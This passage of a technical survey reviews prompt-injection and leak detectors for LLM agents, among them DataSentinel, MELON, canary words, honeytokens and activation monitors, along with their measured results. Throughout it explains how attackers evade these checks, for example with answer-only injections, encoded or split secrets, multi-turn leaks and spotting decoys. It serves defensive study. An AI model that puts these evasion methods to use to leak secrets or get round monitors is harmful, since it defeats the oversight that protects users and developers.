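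DataSentinel barely hindered the attacker. With Claude 4 Sonnet running the application, the injected sentiment task scored 88.8% with DataSentinel in place and 93.8% with no detector. The same copy of DataSentinel caught every ordinary combined attack, so it was working as its makers had described.

Choudhary and colleagues say their attack is structurally similar to the hand-written adaptive attacks from the DataSentinel tests. Yet DataSentinel caught all the earlier attacks and missed most of the new ones. A defender who writes a couple of adaptive attacks and catches them all has therefore learned very little about whether the defense will catch the next one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also bypassed DataSentinel in every case they tried in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports a 100% failure rate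 in its own example of an adaptive attack.

The claim that fine-tuning made the detector worse has weaker support. In the same tests, untrained Mistral-7B missed only 5% to 12% of the new attacks, compared with 47% to 99% for DataSentinel. But it also flagged 79% to 100% of the clean texts. It missed few attacks because it hardly ever printed the key, whether or not the text contained an attack. Liu and colleagues had measured a false positive rate of only 1% to 10% for untrained Mistral-7B, so the two groups can't have used it in quite the same way. They may have used different versions of the model. Choudhary and colleagues link to a version without instruction training, while Liu and colleagues name it only as Mistral-7B. A fair comparison would need an untrained detection model that handles clean text properly. According to the formula above, that model should also fail against the new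 attack.

The attack texts in these tests also contained only the attack. That is realistic for an email, which the attacker writes in full, but less so for a comment on a long shared page.

### Whether the two conditions conflict

Choudhary and colleagues give two conditions, which they call axioms, for how a known-answer detector should handle a contaminated text. As before, E(s, p) is the output of following instruction s within prompt p.

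- **Ignoring the detection instruction:** g(s_d ‖ x_c) ≠ E(s_d, s_d ‖ x_c) = k. The model doesn't print the key.
- **Following the injected instruction:** g(s_d ‖ x_c) = E(s_e, s_d ‖ x_c) = y_e. The model gives the output that the attacker asked for.

A model can easily satisfy both conditions for ordinary injections. If an email tells the model to report that it has sent an invoice, a model that does so satisfies both. But the conditions are compatible only when the two instructions lead to different outputs, and the attacker writes one of those instructions. If the attacker writes an s_e for which E(s_e, s_d ‖ x_c) = k, the second condition requires the key and the first forbids it, so no model can satisfy both for that text, whatever its size or training.

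But a detector doesn't need the second condition. The alarm rule and DataSentinel's training formula both require only that the key be missing from the output on contaminated texts and present on clean ones. A model could logically obey ordinary injections and still withhold the key when a text is designed to extract it. It would break the second condition for those few texts but raise the alarm on every contaminated one. If the simulated attacker searched all possible texts, it would find the ones that Choudhary and colleagues found, and the next training step would penalise the model for printing the key.

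The obstacle is practical. The training loop searched only for short separators and never tried anything like a fluent, deliberate attack of this kind. Choudhary and colleagues doubt that a longer search would help much, because an attacker can phrase the same request in a practically unlimited number of ways. The training would also have conflicting goals, since the model must obey the text it reads except when the text asks for one particular thing. This prediction about what models can learn is plausible, but they haven't proved it or tried the longer training. Experience with image classifiers gives it some support. Nasr and colleagues note that training those classifiers against attacks optimised inside the loop has made them robust, but only to the range of attacks the optimisation covered.

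To make the exception, a model would have to recognise when a text is meant to obtain the key, which requires judging the text's purpose, as an ordinary classifier does. Choudhary and colleagues accept this and conclude that a robust detector must drop the second condition and simply classify. But the method was accurate on ordinary attacks because the model obeyed injected instructions. When Mistral-7B was trained as a classifier on the same material, it raised false alarms on at least a third of the texts in most clean sets. A stronger model may raise fewer, as the judge's performance in the email contest suggests.

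### Attempts at repair

Keeping the detection instruction secret or changing it often would make the attack harder to write. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this wouldn't stop the attack, because the test has a fixed answer however it is worded, while a real task's answer, such as a summary or a spam verdict, depends on the text. A capable model can tell the test from the real task, so an attacker can try to make it behave differently in each.

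The detector could also test parts of a text separately, in case an evasive injection contains an ordinary one. A text of 20 sentences has 210 unbroken stretches of one or more sentences. At 1.6 seconds each, checking them all would take more than five minutes, and each extra check could raise a false alarm. The attacker can also rewrite the inner instruction so that no part triggers the detector.

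*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more efficient search to find the injection inside a flagged text, so that the application can remove it and finish the user's task. It cuts the text into segments where the meaning of neighbouring words shifts. It then looks for the shortest opening stretch that the detector flags, by repeatedly halving the range in which that stretch must end. With 20 segments this takes about five checks. It marks the last segment of the stretch as contaminated, sets it aside and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text. A further step looks for injected data, such as an outside address, which the detector misses because it contains no instruction. This step marks segments after an injected instruction if they make the rest of the document harder for a small language model to predict.

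PromptLocate uses DataSentinel as its detector, retrained with 500 clean and 500 contaminated fragments added to its training data. Jia and colleagues report accurate results against eight adaptive attacks they designed. But the retrained model still has to follow instructions in the text it reads, and the key is in the same prompt, so Choudhary and colleagues' objection also applies to it.

An outside test gave mixed results. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) ran PromptLocate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks with tools whose outputs may contain injections. PromptLocate cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 64% to 26% in the banking tasks, but only from 71% to 66% in tasks on the workplace chat service Slack and from 44% to 39% in the travel tasks. An adaptive attack was probably not a hard test of this defence, because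 it succeeded less often than the fixed attack in all three settings, at rates between 17% and 27%.

Choudhary and colleagues themselves recommend looking at how the detection model arrives at its output, for example at which parts of the prompt it draws on. Qin and colleagues do something similar with the application's own model and use no key at all. They measure attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it processes the prompt. For each of the model's attention heads, the components that compute these weights, they take the ratio

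ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

where S_ins is the total weight on the developer's instruction and S_data the total weight on the untrusted data. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) A ratio near 0 means that the head is attending mostly to the data. One simple classifier uses these ratios to estimate whether the text contains an injection, and another estimates whether the model is about to follow it. The system rejects the text only if both say yes, so harmless injections don't cost the user a summary. Qin and colleagues report near-perfect detection on four tasks and six open models. The method needs access to the model's internal weights during use, which rules it out for a developer who rents a commercial model over the internet.

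## Running the agent twice, once with a stand-in task

A developer who can't see a model's attention weights can still test how much an agent depends on the user's request by withholding the request and checking whether the agent does the same thing anyway. If it does, the instruction probably came from the data. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to build a detector (the name is short for "masked re-execution and tool comparison"). The agent runs once with the user's request and once with a neutral stand-in, with the same tool outputs in both runs. If both runs lead to the same tool call, the detector raises an alarm before the call goes through.

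Write T for the user's request, A for the agent's earlier actions, O for the tool outputs so far and O′ for tool outputs that contain an injection. If a successful attack caused the call a, then removing the request hardly changes its probability:

p(a | T, A, O′) ≈ p(a | O′)

If the call serves the user, removing the request makes it much less likely:

p(a | T, A, O) ≫ p(a | O)

The detector never computes these probabilities, which many commercial models don't reveal. It only compares the calls that the two runs produce.

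### The wording of the stand-in

Deleting the user's request works less well than replacing it with a stand-in task, because the model may treat the tool outputs as examples to imitate and invent further calls. Those calls can match a legitimate call by accident or differ from the attacker's.

Zhu and colleagues therefore replace the request with an order to read a file called random.txt and summarise it. The detector puts all the tool outputs so far into this imaginary file. If the file contains instructions, the model must "follow them first, then do a summarization", without repeating tool calls whose results are already in the file. Two sample conversations precede the order. In one, the model summarises a message about a hobby and calls no further tool. In the other, it finds a request for a weather report in a file and creates the report.

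In the run with the stand-in task, called the masked run, the agent is meant to follow instructions in the data, as DataSentinel's detection model is. Unlike DataSentinel, the masked run needs no secret key, and it uses the agent's own model and tools. The detector records the tool calls from this run without executing them.

### How the detector compares calls

At each step, the detector does the following:

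1. It gives the model the normal prompt and the masked prompt, and collects the tool calls from both.
2. It adds the masked run's calls to a store, which it keeps until the task ends.
3. It writes each call as a short line of text. For `send_email` it keeps only the recipients, and for `send_money` only the recipient and the amount. For all other tools it keeps every argument.
4. An embedding model turns each line into a vector φ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
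5. The detector compares each new call c from the normal run with each stored call h:

sim(c, h) = φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|)

If any similarity is above 0.8, the detector raises an alarm and stops the whole task. Leaving the body of an email out of the comparison helps because the agent rarely words a message identically in two runs.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read today's messages and put any meetings in her calendar. The only message is from a colleague, who writes that the budget meeting is now on Thursday at ten. The normal run calls `create_event(title=Budget meeting, time=Thursday 10:00)`. The message contains no instructions, so the masked run writes a summary and calls no tools. The store is empty, so the event goes into the calendar.

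In an attacked version of this example, a message from a stranger asks the reader to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The masked run follows this request and calls `send_email(recipients=billing@outside.example)`, which goes into the store. The normal run first calls `create_event` as before, which resembles nothing in the store. At the next step, the hijacked agent makes the identical `send_email` call, so the similarity is 1 and the detector stops the task before the email is sent. Without the store, the detector would compare only calls made at the same step and could miss the match.

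If the agent had ignored the stranger, the stored call would have matched nothing and the user would have got her calendar entry. The method therefore avoids much of the waste that Qin and colleagues criticise in detectors that reject every text containing an injection.

### Results on AgentDojo

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, with 97 user tasks and 629 pairs of a user task and an injected task. They used four hand-written attacks. The first two columns of figures are averages over these attacks, and the last comes from runs without attacks.

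| Model | Detector | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 16.1% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o | MELON | 0.2% | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | None | 15.8% | 46.5% | 57.7% |
| o3-mini | MELON | 1.0% | 36.3% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 28.5% | 54.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MELON | 1.3% | 46.3% | 63.9% |

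An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out every step of the injected task, so these rates leave out partial successes. The attack that worked best on GPT-4o was a message posing as the user. MELON cut its success rate from 51% to 1%, but task completion fell from 54% to 33%, largely because an alarm ends the whole job. Repeating the user's request after each tool output recovered much of the loss. With that addition, GPT-4o completed 68.7% of tasks under attack on average, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded.

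GPT-4o also did fairly well when simply asked whether a tool output contained an injection, with 1.3% of attacks succeeding and no false alarms. But the agent completed only 20.8% of user tasks under attack, because this detector stopped the agent whether or not the injection would have worked.

Comparing only tool calls was the most important design choice. When the detector compared the agent's whole replies instead, the message posing as the user succeeded 109 times out of 629, up from about 6. Removing the store raised the number of successes to 11, and deleting the request instead of replacing it raised it to 17. Changing the threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 made little difference, with six or seven attacks getting through at any value.

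He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, repeated the test with a slightly different set of attacks. MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.9% to 0.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 15.5% to 10.5% on Llama-3.3-70B. They don't explain why this last figure is so much higher than the 1.3% that Zhu and colleagues measured on the same model. The AttriGuard test left out attacks on the written answer and tasks that fully hand a decision to outside text, which should have helped MELON because both are difficult cases for it. Attackers who adapted to the detector succeeded far more often.

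### The reported false alarm rate and cost

Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, a paper on fake tools, write that MELON has a 9.28% false alarm rate and doubles the computing cost. Both figures agree with the original, but they need some context. (Their description of the method is less accurate. They write that it hides key data and checks whether the agent behaves differently, whereas it hides the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent behaves the same.)

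The 9.28% is nine false alarms in 97 clean tasks, all with GPT-4o. An appendix to the original paper breaks the false alarms down by type of agent, but those counts add up to eight. Zhu and colleagues say that in every case the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, which Rassul and Rashid don't mention. GPT-4o completed 78 clean tasks without the detector and 66 with it, a difference of 12, so false alarms don't fully explain the lost work. Chance variation between runs may account for the rest.

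The doubling is an estimate based on the extra model call at each step. Zhu and colleagues expected little delay because the two runs can happen in parallel. In tests by He and colleagues during an attack, tasks on Llama took 29.5 seconds instead of 14.2 and used 1.8 times as many input tokens. On Gemini, tasks took 16.6 seconds instead of 11.5 and used slightly fewer input tokens. The Gemini figures probably understate the overhead on ordinary work, because MELON saves tokens whenever it stops a hijacked task early.

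### When the user wants the agent to follow a document

One false alarm came from a user who asked the agent to pay the bill in a file. The bill was for 98.70 and included instructions to pay by bank transfer to a given account. In the normal run, the agent called `send_money` with that account and amount. In the masked run, the agent read the same bill, followed its instructions and made the same call, so the detector stopped the payment.

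Zhu and colleagues argue that such alarms reveal real risks. They have a point, because an attacker who altered the account number in the file could have received the money. But the detector can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, and a user who wants her bills paid will see the alarm as a mistake. The false alarm rate could be far higher than 9% for an assistant that mostly pays invoices and works through to-do lists.

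The result also depends on how the document is worded. If a bill lists an account number without asking for payment, the agent has no instruction to follow in the masked run and will probably just summarise the bill. The payment would then go through whether the account was genuine or forged.

Moving MELON to a new environment can cause new false alarms. *MetaPI* (2026) moved it to other agent benchmarks and reduced false alarms by writing new sample conversations for two of them and excluding some kinds of output from the check.

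### Attacks with no matching tool call

An injection may only need to change what the agent writes. For example, it could make the agent's summary claim that a supplier has new bank details, so that the user herself sends the next payment to the attacker. The agent makes no tool call for the injected task, so the detector has nothing to compare.

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across the three models, and 48 of them worked through the agent's written answer. In ten others, the normal run used information already in the tool outputs, while the masked run called a tool to fetch it again. In four, the agent made up information instead of calling a tool, and in another four, it called tools that didn't exist. The success rates for the same attack imply only 22 full successes, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

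The conditional injections that Chang and colleagues describe should also get through, because the masked run contains no user request that could meet the condition. The original MELON paper does not include a test on these attacks.

### What the proof covers

The original paper's title calls the defence provable, but the proof concerns an extended version that uses n different stand-ins and averages their similarity scores. If the average score for clean actions is expected to be μ, and the alarm threshold θ is higher than μ, then

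probability of a false alarm ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With 100 stand-ins, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, the formula gives about 0.00034, not the 0.00018 printed in the paper. A similar bound applies to misses, but it assumes that attacks score above the threshold on average, which an attacker would try to prevent. Both bounds also require the stand-ins to make independent errors. The stand-ins all run on the same model and read the same text, so an injection that gets past one may well get past the others. Using 100 stand-ins would also add 100 model calls to every step.

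### Variants from 2026

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, reduce the cost by checking only calls that could do serious harm, such as sending or writing something. A small model estimates how much each part X of the prompt supports the proposed call:

Δ(X) = log p(call | whole prompt) − log p(call | prompt without X)

The method divides each value by the length of the call. If a tool output then has a higher value than the user's request, another model removes any instructions from that output and the agent tries again. The small model can score all the shortened prompts in one batch, so harmless steps need little extra time. In a test with a customer service agent on Gemini 3 Pro, the method cut attack success from 89% to 4% and made clean tasks take 1.38 times as long. Kim and colleagues couldn't compare MELON in that test because, they say, it doesn't work for agents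 that converse with a user during the task.

In *AttriGuard*, He and colleagues instead keep the user's request in the second run and weaken the wording of the tool outputs, for instance by changing "You should send the report" to a statement that the text says the report should be sent. If a tool call from the first run doesn't appear in the second, the detector blocks it but lets the agent continue. None of four fixed attacks succeeded. On Gemini, the agent completed 67% of clean tasks with AttriGuard and 54% with MELON, while on Llama it completed 54% with either. AttriGuard was slower than MELON on both models.

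*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also cleans the suspect text and lets the agent continue. It compares four re-runs at each step where a tool returns data. The paper reports false alarms on 2.1% to 5.2% of clean tasks and no successful attacks in its main tests. The false alarm rate is lower than MELON's 9.28%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the models differ.

These methods still have trouble with legitimate use of outside data. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The account number may come from the user or from a bank lookup, but the payment is the same. In 24 such pairs, moving the number from the request to a tool output always shifted a score like the one in *CausalArmor* towards indicating an attack. On average, this harmless change shifted the score further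 than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. In related tests, *AttriGuard* blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Ahad and colleagues didn't test MELON. It might handle Alice's payment better, because an account number alone shouldn't lead the agent to send money in the masked run.

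## Secret words and fake credentials as alarms

MELON can't catch injections that work through an agent's written answer. Some of these are meant to make the model reveal confidential text, such as the developer's instructions or a password. To detect such leaks, a defender can plant a string that has no reason to appear in any answer, then search every answer for it.

### A secret word in the instructions

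A canary word is a random string that a program adds to the system instructions, the text in which a developer tells the model its role and rules. Writing c for the canary word, s_t for the instructions, x for everything else the model reads and f for the application's model, the rule is:

alarm if c ∈ f(c ‖ s_t ‖ x)

Known-answer detection uses the opposite rule, in which a missing key sets off the alarm.

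Two free tools for developers, *Vigil* and *Rebuff*, include this check. By default, Vigil puts a canary word of 16 hexadecimal digits in front of the instructions, and Rebuff uses eight. Even eight digits allow 4.3 billion words, so a chance match is very unlikely. After a leak, Rebuff can store a numerical representation of the message that caused it to help recognise similar messages later.

The documentation of LangChain, a library for building language-model applications, gives an example of the check working. The canary word was 55e8813b, and the program found it in the model's answer, the database command `SELECT HEX('55e8813b')`. This command converts the word to hexadecimal, so if the application had searched only the command's result, 3535653838313362, it would not have raised an alarm.

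A canary word can reveal only a leak of the instructions that contain it. If a stranger's email makes the assistant forward an invoice, the assistant has no reason to repeat its instructions, so the word doesn't appear. To detect hijacked tasks, Vigil has a second mode in which the prompt tells the model to include the word in every answer. A missing word then suggests that the model has stopped following its instructions. As in known-answer detection, a model that does both the original task and the injected one would still pass.

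### The 2025 test of LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested both tools and a third, LLM Guard, on an assistant that could list and read stored documents. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and its instructions were a few lines about what it could do. The attacks were direct injections that asked for those instructions, using five techniques:

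- a plain request
- context ignoring, which adds a disregard sentence
- a long run of repeated characters before the request
- an order to begin the answer with words of agreement
- digits and symbols in place of letters

Gakh and Bahsi call the repeated characters "context manipulation", but the technique is meant to distance the model from its original instructions, not to mislead it about its situation. They combined the techniques into 11 classes and collected 1,000 attacks for each, keeping only attacks that had leaked the instructions. They also added 1,000 ordinary prompts.

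A perfect canary check would therefore have raised 11,000 alarms. Vigil's check raised none, and Rebuff's caught about 1% of the attacks in four classes and 0% after rounding in the other seven.

The model had printed its instructions without the canary word. Gakh and Bahsi suppose that it didn't treat the word as part of the "initial prompt" or "system instructions" that the attacker had asked for. They moved Vigil's word from the front of the instructions to between two sentences, but the check still found nothing. From manual trials, they concluded that the model treated the symbols around Vigil's word as marking a comment, which it could leave out. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because Rebuff's symbols look more like web page comment marks, and the two suppose that the model didn't treat those as marking a comment.

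Telling the model about the word helped. The researchers added a line to the end of Rebuff's instructions saying that the model had a secret and should include it only if someone asked for the secret or for the instructions. The check then caught 41% of the plain requests, 42% of those with altered letters and 94% of requests that combined a disregard sentence with an order to agree. The unweighted average over the 11 classes is 72%, so more than a quarter of the leaks still got through. The fix also depends on the model following the new line, and an attacker who suspects a canary word can ask for the instructions without it.

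### How the complete tools compared

None of the tools has to rely on a canary word. LLM Guard used a classifier trained on known injections. Vigil combined the same classifier with a list of suspicious phrases, a database of known attacks and a canary check. It raised an alarm if both the classifier and the database flagged the input, or if either the phrase list or the canary check found something. Rebuff raised an alarm if any of its four checks flagged the input: phrase matching, a database, a language model asked for a score between 0 and 1, and a canary check.

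| Tool | Leaks detected | Clean prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% | 0.994 |
| Rebuff, with repairs | 98.1% | 3.4% | 0.989 |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0% | 0.912 |
| Gakh and Bahsi's own combination | 98.1% | 1.6% | 0.990 |

F1 is a poor guide here because the test had 11 attacks for every clean prompt. A program that flagged everything would get about 0.96, higher than Vigil's score. Gakh and Bahsi therefore preferred a version of F1 that gives precision much more weight. On that measure, Vigil and their own combination tied for first and LLM Guard came last. They recommend Vigil where false alarms would cause serious problems and Rebuff for average needs.

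The Rebuff figures are for a better version of the tool than the one its developers released. This version has the new canary line, treats a garbled score as a sign of attack, and uses GPT-4o as its scoring model. When GPT-3.5-turbo was the scoring model, it flagged about half of the clean prompts. Even with GPT-4o, an attacker could imitate the layout of the scoring prompt and make the model score a harmless sentence instead of the real message.

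Gakh and Bahsi give no separate false positive rate for the repaired canary check, but their other figures imply that the check flagged at least six of the 1,000 clean prompts. Rebuff as a whole flagged 34, and its other three parts can account for at most 28. The added line therefore probably made the model mention its secret in some ordinary conversations.

The attacks are also dated. Only about 2% of them made GPT-4o leak the instructions, and 19% made Claude 3.5 Sonnet do so. Vigil has had no release since 2023, and Rebuff seems to have had no update since January 2024. Neither tool's developer replied when Gakh and Bahsi reported the faults.

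### Searching for the instructions themselves

Gakh and Bahsi argue that a program could skip the canary word and search each answer for passages from the instructions. This would catch a model that prints the instructions but leaves out the word, which was how the default checks failed. Comparing two texts of perhaps 3,000 characters takes more computation than searching for one word, but it is worth the extra computation if the model never prints that word.

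Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of search. Their filter withheld any answer that contained the full instructions or shared a long enough run of words with them. They tried three attacks on five models with three collections of instructions, 45 combinations in all. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 29% and 99% of the time. With the filter, the success rate fell below 8% in 42 of the combinations, and the highest was 32%, for one attack on Llama-3.

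Those attacks asked for exact copies, which are the easiest leaks for a text search to find. Das and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the output closely matched the original instructions, so they could have missed a leak of one important sentence. Gakh and Bahsi point out that an attacker can ask for the words in reverse order, or for an extra mark before every sentence, and undo the change afterwards.

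PromptKeeper can detect leaks without a matching passage. It uses a statistical test on how likely the model was to produce the answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), it flags answers whose likelihoods differ clearly from those expected for the task. It then generates a replacement using a dummy prompt, as *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes. The test could catch a leak in altered wording, but it requires the model's token probabilities.

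### Fake credentials for an agent to leak

A planted credential, or honeytoken, is a fake password or key that no legitimate task would use. The idea is older than language models. Some websites, for example, have stored decoy passwords beside real ones, so that a login with a decoy reveals that someone has stolen the password file. To protect an agent, a defender can put the fake credential in the agent's prompt or among the files the agent can read. AgentShield, by Rassul and Rashid, combines such credentials with fake tools.

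The defender can raise an alarm when the fake credential appears in text leaving the agent, or when somebody tries to log in with it. Searching the outgoing text can stop the leak before it reaches the attacker. An alarm at login comes later, but it also works if the credential left by a route the defender wasn't monitoring.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built a research prototype around the first kind of alarm and added two other detectors. The attacker they consider hides an injection in outside text to make an agent reveal a credential. The software that runs the agent's tools holds the real credentials, while the model sees planted fakes.

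The prototype makes its fake credentials from real examples. For each credential format, it counts how often each character follows another, adds random noise to the counts and generates new strings from the noisy counts. The noise protects the real passwords by limiting how much any one of them can influence the fakes, but it doesn't guarantee that the fakes look real.

To find out whether someone could tell them apart, Chauhan and Revankar list five checks:

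- how random the characters are
- how typical each pair of neighbouring characters is
- whether the string fits the required format
- whether its runs of digits look normal
- whether a small neural network can learn to separate fakes from real credentials

They don't publish the scores, so there is no evidence yet of how well the fakes passed.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

A detector that also looks for near matches needs a threshold, because an answer may resemble a credential by accident. Chauhan and Revankar set it by split conformal prediction, a method that uses a sample of clean outputs to limit false alarms. (This is a narrower matter than whether a confidence score is accurate.) In its standard form, it works as follows:

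1. Run the detector on n clean outputs and record a suspicion score for each.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false positive rate, α.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 999 clean outputs and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. A new clean output then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it, if it comes from the same mix of outputs as the sample. An assistant tested on short emails and later given software manuals, which are full of example keys, may trigger many more false alarms.

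In a small set of scenarios, 99.8% of clean outputs passed with the conformal threshold, up from 98.4% with a hand-set one, against a target of 99%. Precision and recall were perfect with both, so the benefit was not having to set the threshold by hand.

A low miss rate for leaked fakes doesn't mean that the detector catches most thefts, because the attacker may take a real credential. Suppose that m real and k fake credentials are visible and the attacker picks one at random. If β is the chance of missing a fake that does leak, then

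probability of detection = k / (m + k) · (1 − β)

With two real credentials, eight fakes and β = 1%, the chance of detection is 79%. An attacker who asks for every credential is easier to catch because he also receives the fakes. But if a note beside one password identifies it as the password for the payments account, he can ask for only that one, and the chance of detection falls to nearly zero. Chauhan and Revankar call their formula a modelling assumption and regard such a note as a mistake in setting up the defence.

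### Reading the model before it answers

The second detector in the prototype examines activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. It is meant to detect that the model is about to use a credential before the model writes the first token of its answer.

The place to look is the end of the prompt. These models process text from left to right, so if a password comes before a malicious email, the activations at the password are the same whatever the email says. Activations at the last token can reflect both. The detector therefore reads the final positions in the last quarter of the model's layers and measures how far they lie from normal:

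D = √( Σ (z_j − μ_j)² / (v_j + 0.001) )

Here z_j is one activation, and μ_j and v_j are its mean and variance over 500 clean prompts. A small neural network turns the distances from the different layers into a verdict.

On the open model Qwen-7B, this method reached an AUROC of 0.998 with a false positive rate of 1.5%. Searching the output for exact matches reached 0.73, and the best text method, which compared meanings, reached 0.90. Chauhan and Revankar caution that these are laboratory results, obtained knowing where the credentials were, and that they haven't tested whether a detector trained on one model works on another. Their method also needs access to the model's internals, as does the attention method of Qin and colleagues.

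The detectors then faced single-turn attacks from four public collections, including AgentDojo, with 1,000 clean prompts to measure false alarms.

| Detector | Attacks detected | Clean prompts flagged | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for planted credentials | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Input filter | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Both of the above | 82% | 15% | 122 ms |
| Prototype without activations | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
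| Activations alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The planted credentials raised no false alarms but missed 70% of the attacks. An attack can succeed without revealing a fake credential in readable form, so this result is consistent with the perfect recall in the smaller test.

These figures don't cover credentials that an agent passes to a tool. If a hijacked assistant puts a password in the body of an email, the password is an argument of the `send_email` call and not part of the written answer, so the prototype doesn't search it. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot, because tool calls are where agents mostly use credentials. They recommend searching every call before the agent sends it.

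### Leaks spread over several turns

An attacker can also ask for a password one character at a time. No single answer contains the fake credential, but after enough turns he has all of it. The third detector keeps a running total of how much the answers seem to reveal.

At each turn, a trained network compares the answer with the true secret and 16 alternatives, and gives each a share of the total weight. If p_t is the share for the true secret at turn t, the leakage score in bits is

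score_t = log₂(17 · p_t)

An answer that reveals nothing leaves the true secret with about 1/17 of the weight and scores zero. An answer that gives the secret away completely scores log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. The program adds up the scores. It starts removing suspect words when the total reaches 90% of a set budget and blocks the answer when the total reaches the full budget.

Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, with four to eight leak attempts per conversation. With a budget of 10 bits, the running total detected leaks in 90% of the conversations, at turn nine on average. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that checked each turn separately, detected leaks in 12%. Planted credentials detected them in 6%, and exact search detected none.

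The running total blocked nothing by mistake, but every conversation contained leak attempts, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary use. Each turn can add at most 4.1 bits, so the total takes at least three turns to reach 10. The conversations it missed leaked early and ended before the total was high enough. An attacker can reset the total by starting a new session, unless the developer carries it over.

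### Where to put a fake, and how real to make it

Fake credentials are easiest to search for when they look unlike any other text. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) uses fake credentials made of the word CANARY, a label for the kind of secret and six random characters. Its program searches nine output channels for them and raises almost no false alarms. This format suits a benchmark, but a real attacker could tell the agent to skip anything with CANARY in its name.

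Attackers' software can learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one hacking agent correctly identified decoy computers 97% of the time when its prompt listed clues to look for, and 19% of the time when it didn't. Planted passwords may be harder to spot than decoy computers, but attackers can look for clues in them too.

Weinberg (2026) argues in *PHANTOM* that fake credentials need to fit the organisation as well as have a realistic format. A key with a generic user name looks out of place at a company that names its accounts after its own services. Weinberg generated 32 fakes with such company details and 32 from ordinary templates. The fakes with company details scored 0.71 on how well they fitted the organisation, compared with 0.40 for the template fakes, while their format scores were almost the same (0.88 and 0.84).

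The scores are weak evidence that anyone would be fooled. They came from a set of rules, even the score for "human acceptance", and the rules rewarded the same company terms that the generator had inserted. The fake Amazon keys also have 17 characters after their fixed prefix, while real ones have 16, and the format-checking rule has the same error.

A more realistic fake credential also creates a risk that the user's own agent will try it, so the defender has to put it where an attacker will find it but an agent doing ordinary work will not. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested placement on a mock records service, with small models as the attackers. Unlike a hijacked assistant, these agents were trying to break in, but they faced a similar choice of which credential to use.

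In the first trial, a fake key was in a backup file while a debugging page leaked a real one. The attacking agent never opened the file, but took the real key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key on the debugging page with a fake one. An agent using another model tried the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions, and the service blocked it each time. Because the task told the agent where to look, the result doesn't show that it could have found the key alone, only that it would use it. Removing the leaked key without planting a fake also prevented every theft, so the fake helped only with detection.

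In a later trial, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but visited the debugging page, chose the fake key it found there and lost its access. This happened once, with a small model, but it undermines the usual argument for planted credentials, that only an intruder would use one. Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to undo, such as the 15-minute block used in the tests.

### Altered and encoded copies

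Searching an agent's output for a string works only if the agent writes the string unchanged. An injection can ask for a password in Base64, backwards, with look-alike letters or in two halves, and a plain search will miss it. In Chauhan and Revankar's tests, the text detectors did worse under several such changes, while the activation detector stayed accurate because it reads the model's activations before the model writes the altered copy.

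A defender can decode common formats and search again, but Gakh and Bahsi doubt that a program could cover every transformation a capable model can perform. Searching for short fragments would catch a password split in two, but it would also raise more false alarms, since a fragment of three or four characters can easily appear in ordinary text.

A long document has room to repeat a hidden identifier, which makes the identifier harder to remove than one in a 16-character password. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) hid identifiers throughout planted documents using unusual spaces, invisible characters, look-alike letters and word choice. Its program looks for the identifier when somebody uploads a document to an AI service, not when an agent answers. The program recovered every identifier after ordinary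 copying and clean-up. When an adversary altered the text, the best combination of hiding methods still preserved 97% of identifiers, but a badly chosen combination preserved none because the methods interfered with each other.

An alarm at login works even when the stolen password has been disguised, because the thief has to restore the original before he can use it. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, the service blocked three attacking agents the first time they used a fake key, 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it. But the alarm doesn't go off unless the thief tries the fake, and by then he may already have whatever else the agent sent him.

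## Fake tools that only a hijacked agent should call

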